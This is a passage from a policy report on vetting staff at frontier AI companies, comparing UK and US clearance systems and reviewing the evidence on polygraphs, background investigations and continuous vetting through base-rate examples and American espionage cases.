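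A spying case in July 2026 showed the risk of relying on another country's checks. Belgian authorities arrested a Canadian intern at NATO's military headquarters on suspicion of spying for a third country (McNeil, 2026, *Canadian intern at NATO's military headquarters arrested on espionage charges*). Canada's intelligence service and federal police had vetted her, and its foreign ministry had cleared her. NATO security staff noticed her behaviour and alerted the Belgians. No court appears to have convicted her.

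Canadian officials may have missed a warning sign, or seen it and cleared her anyway. The Bureau, a Canadian news site, reported that a court had upheld a fraud finding against her 11 months before she started at NATO, and that the government would not say whether the finding had come up in her screening. Opposition MPs called it a conviction, but the Calgary's Business article *NATO espionage arrest exposes glaring holes in Canadian security* describes it as an administrative finding about a government hiring process.

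In October a senior adviser to the Canadian prime minister suggested a government-wide registry of clearance information (Bronskill, 2026, *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says*). A registry would help if the ministry never learned of the finding, but not if it knew and decided it didn't matter.

AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, has not created a common clearance. Its main effect on companies has been to ease export rules. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange much American military technology without individual licences.

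One American rule comes close to recognising an ally's clearance. It lets an approved British organisation share unclassified American weapons data with a British employee who is also a citizen of another country, provided the employee has a Secret-level clearance from any of the three governments. A British SC meets this requirement.

This exemption does not cover commercial AI models because they are not on the American list of military items, so it did not help Anthropic's British and Australian researchers in June.

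### A British researcher on an American evaluation

Suppose an AI company's American arm is helping a US agency test whether a new model could plan attacks on military networks. The test material is classified Secret, and the company needs a British researcher from its London office. This example follows the usual procedure for a cleared foreign visitor.

1. The American agency decides whether it can release the material to Britain. If it refuses, the researcher cannot take part, whatever clearance they hold.
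2. A British department agrees that the work needs a clearance and that the researcher should have one. Without its support, the London office has no basis for sponsoring them.
3. The employer completes the baseline check, and UK Security Vetting carries out the Security Check, probably within 25 days.
4. British officials send the Americans a visit request that confirms the researcher's clearance and gives the purpose and dates of the visit.
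5. The company's American arm, which needs its own facility clearance, confirms that it has export permission for any controlled technology involved. It also writes down what the researcher may see.
6. The researcher flies to San Francisco and works only with the released material. They cannot take classified results home on a laptop. The results must travel through channels that both governments approve, and the London office can store them only if it has a Facility Security Clearance.

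The Security Check may be the quickest part of the process, because the release decision has no published deadline. A nuclear evaluation would be even harder, because American law puts information about nuclear weapon design in a special category that the US government can share with Britain only under a 1958 defence agreement. The company would probably have to use American staff for it.

If the researcher moved permanently to the San Francisco office, they would be an employee of the American company and no longer a visitor with British backing. They could then get at most a Limited Access Authorization, a permit for non-citizens that is rarely granted, and could lose access to the evaluation.

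Meanwhile, the researcher may work with the tested model's weights every day in London without a clearance from either country.

### What an arrangement for AI staff would have to settle

The SL5 draft standard leaves open how companies should screen staff in foreign offices to an equivalent level. No government appears to have proposed a joint clearance for AI staff. But sharing vetting results for access to commercial model weights should be easier than sharing clearances, because the weights are not government secrets. Two countries could each vet the people who work on their territory, and the company could accept the results in both offices. Neither country would have to clear the other's citizens or decide which documents to release.

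The British and American governments would first need to agree on levels. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014 and the United States kept its own, so the existing scales do not match. It would be simpler to base the levels on jobs. Staff who look after model weights in either country could have checks as deep as Britain's Developed Vetting (DV) or an American Top Secret investigation, and most other researchers with sensitive access could have something closer to Britain's Security Check (SC).

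The two governments would also have to decide how to treat staff from third countries. Under security agreements, a government normally needs its partner's consent before it shows the partner's secrets to a citizen of a third country. If an AI arrangement copied that rule, an Indian researcher whom Britain had vetted would still need American approval to work on the company's model. In an office of 40 British researchers and 60 from third countries, all 60 would need individual approval. The arrangement should accept a person's vetting whatever their nationality, and let either government object to an individual on stated grounds.

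Each government would also want to know how the other had reached its decisions. British departments are responsible for their own appointments and do not always have to follow the vetting agency's advice. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule the agency in April 2026, after a dispute over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The government also asked Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, to review the vetting system. He does not appear to have published any findings as of early December. An American official relying on a British result would need to know whether a department had approved someone against the agency's advice.

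Sharing adverse information is the most sensitive issue. If Britain suspended a custodian's approval, the San Francisco office would need to know the same day, as American nuclear plants do when another plant finds damaging information about a shared worker. But an intelligence agency may be unwilling to send its evidence abroad, and someone could lose their job in two countries over a false allegation. The governments could report the suspension immediately and share the reasons only when the source allows it. The country that made the decision should hear the appeal, and its partner should restore the person's access if the appeal succeeds.

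## Polygraphs and background investigations: the 2003 National Academies review and later evidence

Britain and the United States would gain little from accepting each other's vetting of AI staff unless vetting finds the people it is meant to find. Researchers have often tested one part of the process, the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. They know much less about background investigations.

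### The National Academies' review

In the late 1990s American officials suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, of giving warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. The Energy Department's examiners decided that he had passed a polygraph in December 1998, but the FBI disagreed after reviewing the results.

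The Department of Energy began planning polygraph screening for about 800 employees in March 1999, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003). Congress raised the number to 13,000 that October and to about 20,000 a year later.

The department also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to assess the evidence. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the resulting National Research Council report, used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. In most of them, volunteers committed a mock crime in a laboratory and then denied it, while seven drew on real investigations. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding.

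Laboratory and field studies both probably exaggerate how well the polygraph works. Laboratory volunteers do not risk their careers by failing a test. In real investigations, researchers often have no independent way to know who was lying. Some examiners had already seen the evidence against the suspect. In other cases the test affected the outcome, for example when a suspect failed, confessed under questioning and so appeared to confirm the result.

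The committee measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect accuracy). The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. The committee concluded that tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection".

Polygraph screening is harder than questioning someone about a known incident because the questions must be broader. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not. An honest engineer might remember a careless remark at dinner and react to the question. When the examinee is a job applicant, the examiner also has to infer future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, such as future spying from past drug use.

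Only one field study dealt directly with screening job applicants, and it was flawed. Four of the laboratory studies simulated screening and found accuracy similar to the rest, but their participants lied about a recent, specific incident. The committee therefore thought that real screening was almost certainly less accurate. It also found evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others suspect them. Both conditions could apply to a Chinese-born researcher at a company looking for Chinese agents. Deliberate countermeasures might reduce accuracy further, especially when the examinee works for a foreign state.

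### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

An agency that uses polygraphs must choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The committee illustrated the effect of that choice with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90, higher than it thought real screening could achieve.

| Threshold | Result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
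| Set to catch most spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to limit false alarms | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the sensitive setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The strict setting, which fails fewer people, raises that to one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass.

The cause is the base rate, *b*, which is the share of spies in the group tested. If the test detects a share *d* of spies and a share *f* of innocent people fail it, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For the sensitive setting, this is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5 per cent. For a failed test to mean a 50 per cent chance that the person is a spy, the agency would have to cut *f* from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent while still detecting 80 per cent of spies.

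The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that any agency still using it should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for rare diseases, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

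In April 2003 the Energy Department proposed keeping its polygraph programme. In 2006 it instead adopted narrower rules that made the polygraph one part of a wider counterintelligence evaluation and, with limited exceptions, stopped managers from penalising an employee for a test result alone. Congress continued to debate the programme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) listed options ranging from expanding it to ending the screening of applicants and employees. The department can still require a polygraph for some jobs in its Human Reliability Program.

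Later research has not overturned the committee's findings. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed this research in 2019 and concluded that the scientific case for the usual questioning method remained weak.

### Three agents in a company of 3,000

Suppose that three of the hypothetical laboratory's 3,000 staff are agents placed or recruited by foreign states, the same share as in the committee's example. Polygraphing everyone on the sensitive setting would flag about 480 innocent people and two or three of the agents. One investigator resolving a case a week would need more than nine years to work through them.

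Testing fewer people helps, as long as the agents are among them. The next table shows the results if all three agents are tested, using the committee's error rates for the sensitive setting.

| Who takes the test | People | Innocent people flagged | Agents flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,000 | 480 | 2.4 | 1 in 200 |
| Broad list for deep vetting | 670 | 107 | 2.4 | 1 in 45 |
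| Narrow list for deep vetting | 215 | 34 | 2.4 | 1 in 15 |

Even for the narrow list, 14 of every 15 people flagged would be innocent. The company might have to take 34 people with access to its model weights off their work while it investigated. On the strict setting, the company would flag only one innocent person on that list but would have an even chance of missing all three agents.

An agent rate of one in 1,000 is probably too high for most workplaces. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that American authorities arrested 20 people for espionage in 1984 and 1985, and that about 1.22 million Top Secret clearances were active in 2015. Combining these figures gives roughly one arrest for every 61,000 clearances. At that rate, the sensitive setting would produce about 12,000 false alarms for each spy it caught. The true rate of spying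 must be higher than the arrest rate, since some spies escape notice, but nobody knows how much higher. Frontier AI companies may also attract more spies than most employers.

### The ban on private employers' tests

An AI company could not lawfully run this programme itself. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, or punishing someone for refusing one. It also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices. California separately bans employers from requiring polygraphs.

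The federal act has several exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees.
- Federal agencies may test certain contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes, including those who work for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.
- Firms that supply guards, alarms or armoured cars may test some job applicants, if their work includes protecting sites such as nuclear plants.
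- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test some applicants and employees.
- Any employer may ask an employee to take a test during an investigation into a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

An employer investigating a loss must explain its grounds for the test in writing beforehand, and needs evidence beyond the test result before dismissing anyone. This exemption fits the science fairly well, because polygraphs have the strongest support when the questions concern a specific incident. If someone copied a model's weights, the company could ask the few suspects to take a test, but it could not test the whole research department every year.

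The exemption for contractors allows OpenAI to advertise jobs that require a polygraph, which government customers require for their own classified work. It probably would not cover a voluntary partnership under the June 2026 memorandum, because a company that only accepts help with vetting is not necessarily a contractor. Officials who wanted to polygraph people with access to commercial model weights would need a contract or a new law.

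### Hunting for leakers in 2025 and 2026

The US government has recently used polygraphs more, mainly to find people who talk to journalists. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI both did so in 2025. In September 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported on a similar inquiry at the Pentagon. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that some of the country's most senior military officials also took tests, and that the leaks concerned weapons stockpiles.

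A leak inquiry is closer than routine screening to the conditions studied in polygraph research, because investigators can ask about a particular disclosure. But if they tested 50 people to find one leaker, then with the committee's error rates for the sensitive setting, about eight innocent people would fail, and someone who failed would have about a one in 11 chance of being the leaker. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn against the certainty that such tests can appear to convey.

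The Pentagon has also taken an interest in using AI to judge whether people are trustworthy. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports critics' view that AI analysis of speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific support and will compound errors. The 2003 committee thought computer analysis might improve polygraph scoring, but found it had not yet done so. Better software could extract more from the recordings, but it could not distinguish fear of being disbelieved from fear of being caught if the body reacts to both in the same way.

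### Americans who became spies

The best evidence on background investigations comes from a Pentagon research centre that has studied American spies since 1986. Its latest study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. It uses public sources, so it leaves out spies who were never caught or whose cases remain secret.

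When they began, 138 of the 209 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of the 62, ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, and two had kept documents after losing access. At least 150 of the 209 (72 per cent) had therefore passed government vetting at some point. People without access have far fewer secrets to sell, so this share does not measure how often vetting fails.

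Most of the cleared spies seem to have turned after they received their clearances. In an earlier study of 150 cases, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. About a quarter of the spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they started spying. A background investigation done years earlier could not have detected these crises.

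Their motives have also changed. Herbig counted every motive that appeared in the public record, so one person may have several.

| Motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Pleasing someone | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Recognition | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
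| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Credit checks are therefore likely to be less useful for detecting recent spies than earlier ones. Disgruntlement and the wish to please a lover or friend leave little trace in official records, and both can develop long after a company hires someone.

Coercion was rare in every period. Herbig and Wiskoff found only one person whom a foreign service had forced to spy by threatening relatives. This weakens the argument that foreign researchers should be kept away from frontier models because hostile states will threaten their families. But the study covers only American citizens. Researchers who are still citizens of China or Russia may be easier to threaten, and the study has no data on how often they are coerced.

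### How well the guidelines predict spying

Of the 150 spies in the 2002 study, 80 per cent had shown at least one problem that the adjudicative guidelines cover. The most common were foreign attachments (44 per cent), debts that made them willing to sell secrets (39 per cent), and heavy drinking and illegal drug use (27 per cent each). The true figures may be higher, because the researchers counted a problem only if it appeared in a public source.

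The study had no comparison group, so these numbers support the guidelines less than they appear to. The researchers did not know how many loyal clearance holders had debts or drank too much, and they warned that these problems cannot by themselves predict espionage. If 20 per cent of loyal clearance holders also had a problem on the list, someone with such a problem would be four times as likely to be a spy as the average clearance holder. At one spy per 61,000 people, the risk would rise to about one in 15,000, so an agency that refused everyone with a problem would reject roughly 15,000 people for each spy it kept out.

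The evidence on foreign ties is somewhat better, but still hard to interpret. Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies and about 4 per cent of the US population in 2000. Foreign intelligence services had recruited about 40 per cent of the spies with foreign attachments, compared with 6 per cent of the others. However, the right comparison is with people who held clearances, and investigators may catch more spies with foreign ties because they watch such people more closely.

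*Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer's older analysis of 148 largely overlapping cases, found that at least 39 per cent of the spies had foreign relatives, a higher share than among cleared staff in general. But in most of those cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives were in or from friendly countries. A company that screened only for relatives in hostile states would have missed many of these spies.

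Fischer also found that people caught before they passed on any secrets were more likely to abuse drugs or alcohol than those who succeeded. The guidelines may therefore be better at identifying careless spies than capable ones.

### Ames, Montes and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and continued until his arrest in 1994. He exposed American agents in Moscow, and according to Wilder, all but one of those who could have warned the CIA about him were executed. He passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, but his spending was easier to see. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary, and told colleagues the money came from his wife's family.

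Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the agency in 1985. She spied for about 16 years, passing a polygraph in 1994, until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She acted out of political conviction and took almost no money, so a check of her finances would have shown little. She is also an exception to the finding that few people seek a clearance in order to spy.

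Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, though he did not work for a foreign state. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported him talking about weapons, and his lawyers told the court that the Air National Guard knew about this when it vetted him. His supervisors later saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

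Vetting failed differently in each case. The CIA had evidence of Ames's wealth but was slow to pursue it, while Montes left little evidence for investigators to find. Teixeira's supervisors saw the warning signs. An AI company could not fix the last problem with a deeper background check, but it could block staff from opening files unrelated to their work.

At least six other Americans kept or received clearances while they were spying, according to Herbig and Wiskoff. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, lost his access in 1990 because an investigator noticed his debts. That stopped him from reaching more secrets, although nobody suspected him of spying until 1998.

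Vetting can also make matters worse. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, a trainee due to be posted to Moscow, after a polygraph revealed his drug use and drinking. In revenge, he sold what he knew, and he fled to the Soviet Union in 1985. An AI company faces the same risk when it removes a researcher who has memorised its training methods, so it should plan such departures as carefully as its vetting.

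### Evidence on continuous vetting

The main argument for continuous vetting is the finding that most spies turn after they are cleared. Herbig and Wiskoff recommended in 2002 that the government spend less on initial checks and more on monitoring. They described an early automated system, then in development, that was expected to find serious problems sooner and more cheaply than reinvestigation every five years.

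More recent figures support that promise for problems such as arrests and debts. DCSA estimates that it now learns of problem behaviour years earlier than it used to. But detecting debts is different from detecting spies, and DCSA does not appear to publish how many spies the system has found. At the government-wide rate, the invented laboratory could expect about 135 alerts a year among its 3,000 staff, and perhaps none of them would concern the three agents.

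The system would probably have worked best against Ames, whose large cash deposits might have triggered an alert about suspicious financial activity. It would have done little against Montes. Teixeira posted his leaks in a private chat group, which record checks do not cover.

Colleagues and counterintelligence officers have often been better than polygraphs at detecting spies. Among people who began spying after 1989, surveillance accounted for 36 per cent of the known methods of detection and tips for 22 per cent, according to Herbig. She puts suspicious polygraph results in a mixed category that includes video monitoring and financial analysis and accounts for 17 per cent. These shares are only a rough guide because agencies keep many of their methods secret.

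Tips depend on people reporting what they see. Jonathan Pollard, who sold secrets from the Naval Investigative Service to Israel, first came under suspicion because colleagues reported his strong interest in documents outside his field, according to Herbig and Wiskoff. But when colleagues twice walked in on Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant, photographing secret documents, they apologised and left.

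### Why refusals leave nothing to measure

Researchers cannot tell whether vetting works because they cannot know what rejected applicants would have done with access. An applicant who was refused over a gambling debt and never stole a secret may have been harmless or may never have had the chance, and the agency can count the refusal as a success in either case.

No responsible agency would test its screening by clearing people it would normally refuse and giving them access to real secrets. The results would also be hard to interpret. Even if the agency cleared 10,000 such people and they were ten times as likely as others to be arrested for spying, researchers could expect fewer than two arrests in two years at the 1984–1985 arrest rate.

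Wilder notes that psychologists can study only the spies who were caught, and that warning signs seem obvious in hindsight even though they also appear in many people who never betray anyone.

Adjudicators sometimes clear people despite a serious problem, by granting a waiver or attaching conditions. Agencies could learn more by comparing how often these people and other clearance holders commit security violations, which are far more common than espionage. If people with old debts or past drug use broke the rules no more often than their colleagues, the case for refusing others like them would be weaker. AI companies that adopt similar criteria could keep the same records from the start.

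### Deterrence, admissions and layers

Supporters of polygraphs and background checks argue, with some justification, that vetting deters people who would otherwise apply or steal, an effect that does not appear in arrest figures. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some deterrent value, because deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, not on its accuracy. Supporters can also cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow over two decades and never had to take a polygraph during his career at the FBI.

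The deterrent does not work on everyone. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, four months after Ames was arrested. Wilder reports that the arrest prompted Nicholson to try because he thought he could do better than Ames at not getting caught. He did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led the CIA and FBI to examine his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him a year later. The committee thought agencies should use the test in this way, as a reason to look for other evidence.

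Vetting may also have stopped Glenn Shriver, an American whom Chinese intelligence officers paid $70,000 while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before the CIA had hired him. Officials have not said publicly how they discovered him, so the interviews, the polygraph or a source in China may have exposed him.

Polygraph interviews also lead some applicants who believe in the machine to admit things that no database contains, such as drug use, theft or careless handling of documents. These admissions are useful for judging honesty and reliability, but they are much weaker evidence that an agency is finding spies. The National Research Council warned that agencies should not rely on the test to find serious violators who do not confess, and a foreign agent has more reason than most people to keep quiet.

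The company could also combine several screening methods. If it followed a first test with another that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, counting only people flagged by both would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 480 to about 77, and the number of agents flagged from 2.4 to 1.9. Real tests are unlikely to be independent, since someone who is nervous in one interview may well be nervous in the next. The committee saw good reasons to think that combining methods would help, but found no serious research on it.

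Overconfidence is a risk with any number of layers of security. The committee feared that agencies that trusted the polygraph would relax their other precautions. The FBI made the opposite mistake while searching for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen. It kept suspecting Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer, after he passed a polygraph.

The more useful security layers at an AI company are those that work without anyone knowing who the agent is. Even if vetting caught 80 per cent of agents, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one of the three went undetected. The SL5 draft's two-person rule and data limits would restrict what an undetected agent could take.
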